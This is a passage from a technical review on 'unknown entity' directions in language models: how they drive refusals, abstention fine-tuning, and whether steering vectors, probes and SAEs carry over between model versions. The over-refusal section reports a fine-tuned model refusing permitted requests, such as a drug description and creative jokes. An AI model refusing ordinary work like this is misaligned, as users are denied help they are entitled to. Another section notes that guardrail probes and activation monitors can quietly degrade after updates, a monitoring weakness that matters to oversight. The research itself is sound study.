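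In the chat version of Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, the best latent separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The test covered films, cities and songs, because this model refused almost all questions about players. In other text, this latent is active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". Latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B showed a similar separation between correct and wrong answers.

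This latent is a better candidate than familiarity for detecting a wrong answer about a known entity, but the test doesn't show that it can. The model presumably got more questions wrong about unknown entities than about known ones, so a latent that tracked only familiarity would also have scored above 0.5. A stricter test would use only known entities and compare the facts the model got right with those it got wrong.

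The SAE for Gemma 2B also came from the chat model, so the result doesn't show whether this signal existed before fine-tuning. The latent predicts errors before the model answers, but it evidently doesn't always prevent them, since the researchers selected questions that the model went on to answer. They didn't report steering with the latent, so its influence on refusal is unknown.

### Removing unknown facts from the training answers

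Abstention training usually changes the replies to questions that the model fails to answer correctly. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) also changed the replies that still give an answer. They use this approach, which they call knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, to avoid training a model to state facts that its base model doesn't know.

Their main method splits each training answer into separate claims. For each factual claim, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. The researchers applied this method to about 3,500 conversations for Qwen3 4B and got 302 refusals.

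When the researchers asked the model trained to abstain for biographies of 500 people, it refused 252 times. A model trained on the original conversations refused 4 times. Most of the new refusals were appropriate. The model trained on the original conversations had answered 248 of those 252 requests, and in 224 of these answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer.

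Another experiment kept the number of refusals at 302 and answers at 1,777 but varied what share of the answers' factual claims were known.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals on 500 biographies | Refusals on 500 other entities |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 97 |
| 50% | 13 | 45 |
| 0% | 4 | 22 |

How often the model refuses thus depends on more than the refusal examples. According to Kang and colleagues, if the training answers contain unknown claims, many of the unfamiliar examples show the model answering anyway, and it imitates them. If the answers contain only known claims, most of the unfamiliar examples show refusal. The answers also differed in length, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first row to 12.6 in the last, which could also have affected how often the model refused.

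Later stages of post-training can also add refusals. Becker and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on the same biographies. The model refused 9 requests after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning. These checkpoints would suit a study of when familiarity becomes connected to refusal, since most of the increase in refusals came during preference training.

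### Over-refusal

The knowledge-aligned model also refused more questions that it should have answered. Becker and colleagues compared it with the ordinary model on three sets of questions, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable ones. They report precision and recall, which convert to these refusal rates:

| Why the unanswerable questions have no answer | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
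|---|---|---|
| They assume a false relation between things | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| They ask about invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Invented concepts replace nouns in real questions | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The gap between the two rates grew from 32 to 40 points for invented concepts and from 27 to 32 points for replaced nouns, but shrank from 45 to 42 points for false relations. This is roughly what one would expect if the training strengthened a link between unfamiliarity and refusal, because invented words are unfamiliar, while a question with a false premise can consist entirely of familiar words.

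Some needless refusals had nothing to do with unfamiliarity. The trained model declined to describe Lovenox, a blood clot drug, although all 21 claims in the ordinary model's description were correct. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing, including one for a short joke about a man who works at the IRS.

Becker and colleagues trace the creative-writing refusals to the training data. The 302 refusals included replies to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!", where the rewriting model had wrongly treated the remaining information as insufficient. In 7 cases it had refused even though the filter had removed no claims. The trained model seems to have learned from these examples to decline creative requests as well as unfamiliar ones. As a simple first fix, the researchers suggest not letting the rewriting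 model refuse when no claims have been removed.

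## Does a steering direction still work on another version of the model?

A developer who has found an "unknown" direction in one model may want to keep using it after an update. Reusing the vector itself is simplest, but it works only if the new model uses the same coordinates. Reusing an SAE dictionary also requires activations of a similar size, because each latent has a fixed threshold. Reusing the method for finding the direction, such as the separation score or a difference of averages, requires only that the new model have a familiarity signal.

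### Why sibling models share coordinates

Nothing in the pretraining objective determines which direction a model uses for unfamiliarity. Suppose we rotate the whole residual stream of a trained model, so that every vector $x$ becomes $xQ$ for some rotation matrix $Q$. We also multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, and replace each matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from it with $Q^{\top}W_{\text{in}}$. The rotations cancel,

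$$(xQ)(Q^{\top}W_{\text{in}}) = xW_{\text{in}},$$

so the model gives the same outputs as before. (The normalisation steps between layers complicate this slightly.) Two models can therefore behave identically while representing every property along a different direction.

In a toy model with two coordinates, the first represents "athlete" and the second "unfamiliar", and Wilson Brown is at $(2,1)$. Rotating the space a quarter turn moves him to $(-1,2)$ and the unfamiliar direction from $(0,1)$ to $(-1,0)$. Projecting his new position onto the new direction still gives an "unfamiliar" strength of 1, but projecting it onto the old direction gives 2, his "athlete" strength. Steering the rotated model with the old vector would therefore make a name seem more like an athlete's without changing its familiarity.

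Separately pretrained models start from different random weights, so nothing makes them learn the same directions. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so it begins fine-tuning with the same directions as the base model. Fine-tuning can still change individual directions, but it is unlikely to rotate all of them together, because that would require coordinated changes to every weight matrix and wouldn't lower the loss.

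If the two versions' coordinates are unrelated, a vector from the old version is no better than a random one in the new version. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in $n$ dimensions add up to 1, so in a random unit vector each averages $1/n$. The cosine between two random directions is the coordinate of one along the other, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{n}$. In Gemma 2 2B, where $n = 2304$, this is $1/48$, or about 0.02. A push of 400 along such a vector moves the activations by only about 8 along the right direction, and is as likely to move them backwards as forwards. A cosine above 0.1 would occur by chance about once in a million pairs.

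### From a base model to its chat version

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured how far post-training moves the weights in eight pairs of base and chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, Wang computed the cosine between the base and chat weights, and the size of the change relative to the base weights,

$$\epsilon = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{chat}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert},$$

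averaging both over the layer's weight matrices.

| Pair | Cosine | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | above 0.999 | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | above 0.999 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | above 0.999 | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.998–0.999 | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.990–0.995 | 15.6% |

Post-training changes almost every matrix, but only slightly. A second test is better evidence that the base and chat models share coordinates. Wang gradually mixed the base weights into chat models and measured how well the mixtures predicted text. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, no mixture did worse than the chat model. If the two versions had used different coordinates, a half-and-half mixture should have predicted text very poorly. The smallest Llama was an exception, as its loss rose by about 2.7 nats, mostly because of its last layer.

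Small changes in weights can still matter. In Gemma 2 2B, post-training changed layers 5 to 14 the most, by about 6%, including layer 9, where the familiarity latents peak. Wang judged 12 of the chat model's 26 layers similar enough to share with the base model, but replacing them with their base versions lowered the chat model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 56.9% to 51.7%.

The weight comparison makes it plausible that a familiarity vector still works after chat fine-tuning, but only an intervention can show that it does. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering with the base model's direction for unknown entities increased refusals in the chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Du and colleagues studied other directions and found that truth directions carried over well, but refusal directions often didn't.

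Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, copied vectors in both directions. They used reinforcement learning to find one vector per layer that made a model better at mathematics, leaving the model's weights fixed. They then inserted these vectors into sibling models without any translation and computed

$$\text{gain kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the sibling's vectors} - \text{accuracy without vectors}}{\text{accuracy with its own vectors} - \text{accuracy without vectors}}.$$

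| Family | Base vectors in the chat model | Chat vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

All six values are well above zero, which would be surprising if the sibling models used unrelated coordinates. Transfer worked better from base to chat than from chat to base, and base-to-chat transfer is what reusing a familiarity vector from pretraining requires. Du and colleagues found the same asymmetry with whole activation vectors. The likely reason in both cases is that vectors from the chat model can depend on what fine-tuning added.

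However, some of this transfer may be superficial. In a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt produced about three quarters of that vector's gain. A vector that promotes a word can work in any version of the model with the same output vocabulary, even if the versions represent more abstract properties differently.

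Reading a direction can also fail where the weights barely changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that Das and Fioretto applied probes from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B to its chat version, whose weights differ by only 1.5%, and found lower accuracy at most layers. The damage depends on the measure, since the paper's own probes for the same pair kept their false-alarm rate within a factor of two at an unchanged threshold. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also reports that a probe trained at one checkpoint can lose accuracy after post-training.

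### Reusing an SAE dictionary

In 2024, researchers tested whether SAEs transfer between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first Gemma 2B. For each model, they trained one SAE on the middle layer of the base version and another on the same layer of the chat version. They then ran the chat version with its activations at that layer replaced by each SAE's reconstruction in turn. If a reconstruction loses information that later layers need, the model gets worse at predicting text.

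In Mistral, the base SAE did almost as well as the one trained on the chat model, though it needed more active latents. The results for Qwen were similar. The main failures were at tokens with unusually long activation vectors, such as the marker that opens a text. These tokens made up less than 1% of the total, but their errors spread to later tokens, so the researchers excluded them from most of the comparison.

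In the first Gemma 2B, the SAE trained on the base model didn't work on the chat model. This may be because post-training changed the weights so much. By Wang's measure, they changed by 61%, compared with 4.9% for Gemma 2 2B. An SAE trained on a base model therefore may not work on the chat version.

Adapting a base-model SAE to the chat model can take much less data than training a new one. After further training on 5 million chat activations, the Mistral base SAE matched an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. This further training used about 0.6% as much data and also fixed the SAE's problem with tokens that have long activation vectors.

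These tests measured average reconstruction over ordinary text, and both SAEs did worse on conversations. A dictionary could also pass them without preserving the unknown latent in Gemma 2 2B, which is active so rarely that even a large error in it would barely change the average. The steering results and Che and Li's detection scores, obtained by applying the base dictionary to the chat model, are better evidence that this latent survived fine-tuning.

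A developer could also train a crosscoder on both versions at once, as Minder and colleagues did, but would have to train another one for each new pair of models.

### A different post-training recipe on the same base

Two chat models can inherit the same familiarity signal but differ in how strongly it affects refusal. Suppose again that the tendency to refuse is $R = g\,(x \cdot d)$, where $g$ is the strength of the connection from the familiarity direction $d$ to refusal. If one fine-tuning recipe produces a $g$ half as large as another's, the same push along $d$ has half the effect. A developer might need to raise α from 400 to 800 to make up the difference, but in the Leo Barnhorst example Gemma's replies had started to break down at 700.

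There is good reason to expect $g$ to vary. In OLMo 3 7B, for example, refusals rose sharply during preference training. The vector for unfamiliarity may have stayed the same, but Becker and colleagues didn't measure it.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied how the training method affects refusals of harmful requests. They compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning about safety, and preference training with ORPO, using the same source data and starting from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Fine-tuning with reasoning changed how refusal works inside all three models. The refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from fine-tuning with reasoning.

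The base model also affected how reliably the researchers could steer refusal. In the Llama versions, steering quickly damaged general ability, measured on a subset of MMLU.

| Steering strength | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Random guessing on MMLU scores about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. At a steering strength of 5, the version trained with reasoning lost 7 points and the other two lost 17 to 19, although all three came from the same base. The Gemma versions lost almost no accuracy when steered.

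This result concerns safety refusal, and familiarity directions may be more stable because they represent something about the input. Still, the result shows that a steering strength chosen for one chat model can be unsafe for a related one. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction from a Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning worked well in Meta's own chat model, which was trained with a different recipe.

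### From one release to the next

The name of a new release often doesn't reveal how the developer made it. A developer might repeat post-training on the same base model, continue pretraining the old model on new text, or pretrain a new one from scratch. In the first case, the two releases share a base model, so the evidence above applies.

Continued pretraining moves the weights much further than post-training does. Wang compared Qwen2.5 base models with their Coder and Math versions, which developers made by training the base models on large amounts of code or mathematics. The weight cosines were between 0.53 and 0.75. (Wang's abstract calls the Coder model "independently trained", but the main text explains that it started from the Qwen2.5 base.)

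Two versions of a model can have a low cosine similarity between their weights even when their residual streams use the same coordinates, because the neurons inside a feed-forward layer can be reordered without changing the layer's output. When Wang shuffled these neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the cosine between that layer's feed-forward weights and the chat model's fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. The layer still computed the same function, so a familiarity vector would have worked exactly as well as before.

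Replacing part or all of a single layer with the base model's version raised the loss by up to 9.1 nats in the Coder model and up to 6.5 nats in the Math model. The base model's layers no longer work properly in either, so both models' coordinates have probably diverged from the base model's to some degree.

Steering vectors can partly carry over between versions of a model. In Sinii and colleagues' experiment, vectors from the Qwen2.5 base models kept about a third of their gain in the Math models (0.36 for the 1.5B model and 0.32 for the 7B). Vectors from the 7B Math model kept 0.74 of their gain in the base model but made the 7B chat model worse, with a score of −0.34. The Math and chat models are both derived from the base model, so vectors may carry over less reliably between two derived models than between either one and the base.

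Updates smaller than continued pretraining can also make a direction out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) applied probes trained on base-model activations to updated models. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, had little effect on the probes. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights often degraded them, though the effect varied sharply between probes. The updated models' activations usually still contained the information, but no longer along the old direction.

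Continued pretraining may also change what the familiarity signal measures. In Brzezinka's comparison, familiarity followed page views more closely in models given extra pretraining on Polish text than in their base models. A model also learns about new people from the added text, so a direction that still works should give different readings for some names.

### Translating a direction for a model pretrained afresh

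If the new model was pretrained separately, copying the old vector won't work, even if the two models have the same shape. But if both represent similar properties, a linear map may be able to translate between their coordinates.

To fit such a map, researchers run models A and B on the same texts and save the residual stream vector of each model at the same place. Each text $i$ gives a pair $(a_i, b_i)$. They then look for the matrix $M$ and offset $c$ that minimise

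$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (a_i M + c) \rVert^2 + \rho \lVert M \rVert^2.$$

The first term measures the map's error in predicting B's vectors from A's. The second penalizes large entries in $M$, which helps because a map between two models with 2,304 dimensions each has 5.3 million entries. The texts can be ordinary sentences, with no labels for which names are familiar.

A steering direction is a change in activations. If steering moves A's vector from $a$ to $a + d$, the translated vector moves by

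$$\big((a+d)M + c\big) - \big(aM + c\big) = dM,$$

so the translated direction is $dM$, rescaled to the desired length. The offset cancels. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which moves steering vectors from small models to larger ones, gives a formula that keeps the offset. This adds the same constant vector to every translated direction, whatever the direction represents.

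A detector needs a different translation from a steering direction because it reads activations instead of changing them. Suppose B stores A's first coordinate at twice the size and its second at half the size, so that $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(2x_1, x_2/2)$. The steering direction $(1,1)$ becomes $(2, 0.5)$. A detector that computes $x_1 + x_2$ in A needs the weights $(0.5, 2)$ in B to give the same score. With the weights $(2, 0.5)$, it would compute $4x_1 + 0.25x_2$ and almost ignore the second coordinate. In general, researchers fit a second map from B to A and use its transpose to carry detectors from A to B.

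If the map between two models is a pure rotation, the two translations are identical, so rotations are a useful test of how similar separately trained models are. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared rotation-like maps with unrestricted linear maps for transferring truthfulness detectors between three language models. The rotation-like maps did about as well, which supports the idea that much of the difference between these models is a choice of coordinates.

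### Other sizes and families

Models of different sizes usually have residual streams of different widths, so a vector from one can't be used in the other without a map. Chen and colleagues tested maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which were trained on similar data. They fitted a map from each model to the other, with a penalty that made each map approximately undo the other.

One test used a linear map to join the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other. The loss was 3.28 with the 2B model first and 2.73 with the 9B model first, both worse than the 2B model (2.52) or the 9B model (2.36) alone. Even within one family, a linear map therefore loses information that later layers use. Chen and colleagues also transferred an SAE from the 2B model to the 9B model, and the share of variance it failed to explain rose from 0.21 to 0.42. A transferred SAE works better as a starting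 point for training, which took 30–50% less computation than training from scratch in two small Pythia models.

Chen and colleagues took steering vectors that make a model reply in a particular language and translated them for use in another model. The translated vectors worked nearly as well as that model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others. Success with one direction is therefore weak evidence that another will work, and an average over many directions would hide these differences. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) instead fits the map between models to the vectors they use to score output words. It reports that steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model.

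*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) describes a way to translate latents from Gemma Scope into steering directions for GPT-2, Qwen and Llama models. The familiarity latents also come from Gemma Scope, so one could try this method on them. Sadeghi and Becker list Oozeer and colleagues (2025) among studies that moved steering vectors between models with linear maps or autoencoders.

Sadeghi and Becker come closest to testing a familiarity direction across model families. They used chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text. To find an "unknown" direction, they gave each model 4,000 factual questions and collected six answers to each. The direction is the average vector for questions the model never answered correctly minus the average for questions it answered correctly at least once.

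They then steered each model with its own direction, with the directions from the other two models, and with a random direction. They set the steering strengths so that every direction had the same side effect on neutral text. The table shows the rise in "I don't know" replies, in percentage points, on questions where the model had originally given an unstable wrong answer.

| From → to | Translated direction | Target's own direction | Random direction |
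|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 12.0 | 30.1 | 9 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 23.9 | 30.1 | 9 |
| Llama → Gemma | 10.4 | 18.3 | 1 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 7.3 | 18.3 | 1 |
| Qwen → Llama | 13.2 | 44.4 | 7 |
| Gemma → Llama | 14.4 | 44.4 | 7 |

The translated directions had between 30% and 79% of the effect of the target's own direction. Those figures include abstentions that steering in any direction would cause. Subtracting a random direction's effect from both the translated direction's effect and the target's own leaves roughly 14% to 71%. In Qwen, the direction from Llama had barely more effect than a random one. The six results come from only three models, so they aren't independent.

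Detectors carried over much better, keeping 89–96% of their above-chance AUROC in all six cases. A translated direction may therefore be more useful for flagging questions that a model probably can't answer than for making it abstain. Performance depends heavily on the translation method, as the example with unequal scaling suggests. A truthfulness detector carried from Llama to Gemma kept 89% of its above-chance performance with the correct translation, but only 10% with the one meant for steering directions.

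This "unknown" direction differs from the familiarity directions in Gemma 2. Sadeghi and Becker read it after the whole question, not at the name. The model already abstained on 68–92% of the questions with no correct answer, so the direction mainly separates upcoming abstentions from correct answers. It may therefore represent the decision to abstain more than unfamiliarity. All three models had also gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the shared part comes from pretraining.

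Some of the lost steering effect may be due to the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts used to study truthfulness and sentiment. A map fitted on questions about people and places might work better for familiarity.

Cosines are also harder to interpret here than between random directions, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Even a meaningless difference between two groups of texts tends to point along the directions with the most variation. When Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the labels in the truthfulness and sentiment data, the translated directions could reach cosines between 0.12 and 0.66 with the target's own direction by chance, so the 0.02 benchmark would be far too lenient for such comparisons.

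A direction can also be useful despite a low cosine. The "unknown" direction carried from Qwen to Gemma had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own, yet it raised abstention by 7.3 points. For truthfulness and sentiment, Gemma's difference of averages has a large component that has little to do with the property. If the same is true here, two directions could differ in that component and still share the part that affects abstention.

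### Searching again in the new model

The method for finding a direction carries over to other models better than the direction itself does. The separation score that Ferrando and colleagues developed on Gemma 2 also found latents in Llama 3.1 8B, and Vicentino found a latent that separates known from unknown entities in Qwen3.6-27B. Sadeghi and Becker's difference of averages raised abstention on unstable wrong answers by 18 to 44 points in all three of their models.

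However, a developer can't reuse the old model's labels for the search, because they reflect which questions the old model could answer, and this varies between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured the agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got values from 0.56 to 0.65.

The developer also has to choose again between the best detector and the best steering direction. The directions that detected best had 21–64% as much steering effect as the difference of averages for truthfulness, and 73–100% as much for "unknown". The weaker steering fits the earlier result in Gemma 2 9B, where the unknown latent that detected best barely affected attention.

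The old layer, counted as a fraction of the model's depth, is a reasonable place to start. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, detection of "unknown" varied little across layers from three eighths of the model's depth onward. The old strength is not a reasonable starting point, because the length of the residual stream vector can differ greatly between models. At the layers they used, it was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma 3. A steering vector of length 400 would be 40 times as long as the residual stream vector in Llama, but only 1% as long in Gemma 3.

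## How can one check a familiarity direction after a model update?

Researchers have not agreed on a standard test for whether a familiarity direction still works after an update. The checks in this table combine published methods, and nobody has validated the full sequence. The order matters because a failure at an early step can look like a failure at a later one.

| Check on the new version | Failure it can reveal |
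|---|---|
| 1. Sort the entities into known and unknown again | The old labels are out of date because the new version knows more |
| 2. Measure how well the old direction separates the two groups | The direction no longer tracks familiarity |
| 3. Steer with the direction and count refusals | Refusal no longer responds to the direction |
| 4. Steer with random directions of the same length | Any push of that size has the same effect |
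| 5. Reset the strength and count refusals on known entities | The old strength is too weak, or it makes the model refuse questions it can answer |

The developer should run the same checks on the old version, with the same prompts. Otherwise, a weakness that was already there could look like damage from the update.

### Labels and separation

Suppose the new version now knows 30% of the songs on the old "unknown" list. Even a perfect unknown latent would then be active on only 70% of that list, so its separation score would be 0.7 instead of 1. If the new version refuses 60% of questions about songs it doesn't know and 5% of questions about songs it knows, its refusal rate on the old list is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 43.5%. A developer who expected 60% might wrongly conclude that the link to refusal had weakened.

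Ferrando and colleagues labelled an entity "known" if the model gave at least two correct facts about it and "unknown" if it gave none. This rule also works for an updated model, but the prompt should require an answer. Otherwise, the rule would label every entity that a chat model refuses to discuss as unknown. The test on recent songs also needs new titles, because the original songs came out after August 2024 and a newer model's training data may include them.

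The second check is to compute the old direction's strength at the last token of each name, then use these values to compute the AUROC between the two groups. An SAE latent also has a fixed threshold, so if the update made all activations smaller, the latent could stop activating even though the strength before thresholding still ranks the names correctly. If the AUROC is good but the separation score is poor, one can therefore keep the old direction and change only the threshold.

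If the AUROC has dropped as well, the next step is to fit a new direction at several layers of the new version. If one of these directions separates the names well, the signal is still present but its direction or layer has changed. If none does, the signal may have weakened, or the new version may represent it in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

### Refusals and random directions

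The third check needs more than one strength, because the old α may be far too large or too small for the new model. The method for counting refusals may also need to change. Ferrando and colleagues searched for stock phrases, but an update can change how a model words its refusals, and the old phrase list would then miss many of them. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* avoids most of this problem by asking the model to give a fixed marker instead of an answer when it declines, and it uses a second model to grade the remaining replies.

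For the fourth check, the random directions should again be SAE latents from the same layer, but 10 are too few. A useless direction still has a 9% chance of beating all 10, and lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 random directions.

### When a direction detects familiarity but doesn't change refusals

In the earlier formula for refusal, $R = g\,(x \cdot d)$, the second check tests only whether $x \cdot d$ differs between known and unknown names. The third check depends on the connection strength $g$, which an update can change even if $x \cdot d$ stays the same for every name.

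After an update, a direction may still separate known from unknown names but no longer cause refusal when added to a known name. In an invented model with two coordinates, known names are at $(0,0)$ and unknown names at $(1,1)$, both before and after the update. The old version refuses when the first coordinate is at least 1, and the new version refuses when the second one is. The direction $(1,0)$ separates the names perfectly in both versions. Adding two units of it to a known name gives $(2,0)$, which makes the old version refuse but not the new one. Adding $(1,1)$, the difference between the group averages, causes refusal in both.

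A direction can detect a feature well without being useful for steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. They scored each latent on both and found that few score high on both. An SAE latent also uses separate vectors for detection and steering, the first from the encoder and the second from the decoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, the known latent separated known from unknown names well but didn't reduce refusals, even though no model update was involved.

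A failed causal check is therefore evidence of a changed connection only if the direction steered the old version. In that case, the familiarity signal has survived, but the update has changed how the model uses it. The connection may have weakened, or refusal may now depend on another part of the difference between known and unknown names, as in the example. To tell these apart, one can fit a difference of means in the new version and steer with it. If this works at an ordinary strength, refusal probably depends on a part of the difference that the old direction misses.

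If no familiarity direction changes refusals, one can test the method with a direction fitted to the contrast between refused and answered questions. If that direction changes refusals, the connection between familiarity and refusal has probably weakened. If it also fails, the problem may be the choice of layer, tokens or intervention strength.

### An SAE latent or a difference of means?

A developer who has to fit a new direction can search for an SAE latent again or compute a difference of means. The main published comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested 500 concepts at two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The methods that learn from labelled text had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

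To evaluate steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
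| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The method in the third row is the closest to a familiarity latent, because researchers also choose familiarity latents by how well they separate labelled examples. It detects concepts nearly as well as the difference of means but steers less well. Choosing latents by detection greatly improved their AUROC but did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering is larger for the linear probe, which has almost the best detection and the worst steering in the table.

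Later studies found that SAEs steer models better when researchers choose latents for their effects. Arad and colleagues improved steering two- to threefold by discarding latents with low output scores, which made SAEs competitive with supervised methods. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose latents by how they change the model's confidence in its next token, which beat selection by output score in all three models tested.

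In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these latents scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but below prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best latent-tag matches for each site, while Wu and colleagues tested concepts regardless of how well a latent fitted them. The newer result therefore applies to concepts that SAEs capture cleanly, and familiarity may not be one of them.

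All of these studies steer models towards topics and styles, not refusals. The closest evidence on refusal comes from Che and Li, who found that a difference of means accounted for more of Gemma's natural gap in abstention than either SAE latent did. A difference of means also needs no dictionary for the new version. It therefore seems the better first choice, as long as the known and unknown names are otherwise similar. If they aren't, it will pick up their other differences too. An SAE latent is easier to inspect, since one can read the texts that activate it.

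*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a hybrid baseline that subtracts one group's average SAE activations from the other's, keeps only the largest positive and negative differences, and builds the steering vector from those latents. This could help if the SAE splits unfamiliarity among several latents.

### Resetting the strength

The original experiments used an α of about twice the length of the residual stream vector. If $N_{\text{old}}$ and $N_{\text{new}}$ are the typical lengths at the chosen layer and tokens, the equivalent strength in the new version is

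$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha_{\text{old}}\,\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}}}.$$

For example, an α of 450 with a length of 225 becomes 180 if the new length is 90. The rescaled α is only a starting point, because the connection to refusal may have changed too. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for every latent, chose one using some of the replies, and measured its effect on the rest. Using the same replies for both steps would overstate the effect.

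The developer also has to decide what to optimise. In AxBench, stronger steering made models follow instructions less well with every steering method. For refusals, the corresponding cost is mostly on known entities, as in these invented results:

| Strength, as a multiple of $N_{\text{new}}$ | Refusals on unknown entities | Refusals on known entities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 5% | 30 points |
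| 0.5 | 50% | 8% | 42 points |
| 1 | 72% | 15% | 57 points |
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 17 points |

The third row has the largest gap, but the model still refuses three times as many questions about known entities as it did without steering. Counting refusals only on unknown entities would lead to choosing the last row, where the model also refuses most questions about known entities.

### The Refusal Index

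A model can get a question about a known entity wrong, so the two refusal rates don't fully measure whether it refuses the right questions. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* proposes measuring this with the Refusal Index, which is Spearman's rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it would answer incorrectly. A value of 1 means that both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are uncorrelated.

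A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so the method estimates the correlation in four steps:

1. Ask every question and allow the model to refuse.
2. Ask the refused questions again and require an answer.
3. Count the questions in each of four groups, according to whether the model refused and whether its answer was wrong.
4. Assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for difficulty, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Find the $\rho$ that best fits the four counts and convert it with $\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$.

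In a hypothetical comparison, two versions of a model each refuse 50 of 100 questions, and each would get 50 right if it had to answer them all.

| | Refused, would be wrong | Refused, would be right | Answered wrongly | Answered correctly | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| New version | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | −0.30 |

When the refusal rate and the error rate are both 50%, the share of questions that the model refuses and would have answered wrongly is $\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$. The old version's share of 0.40 gives $\rho \approx 0.81$ and an index of 0.80. The new version's share of 0.20 gives $\rho \approx -0.31$ and an index of −0.30. Both versions refuse equally often, but most of the new version's refusals are on questions it could have answered correctly.

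In this example, accuracy among the answers given would also show the problem, since it falls from 80% to 40%. But an update that adds knowledge can raise that accuracy even if the model's refusals are no better targeted than before. The index is meant to separate added knowledge from better-targeted refusals.

The published results include a real case similar to the invented one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Qwen2.5 72B refused 74% and GLM-4.5-Air refused 71%. Both answered about 5% of all questions correctly, but their Refusal Indices were 0.49 and 0.15, so Qwen was considerably better at refusing the right questions.

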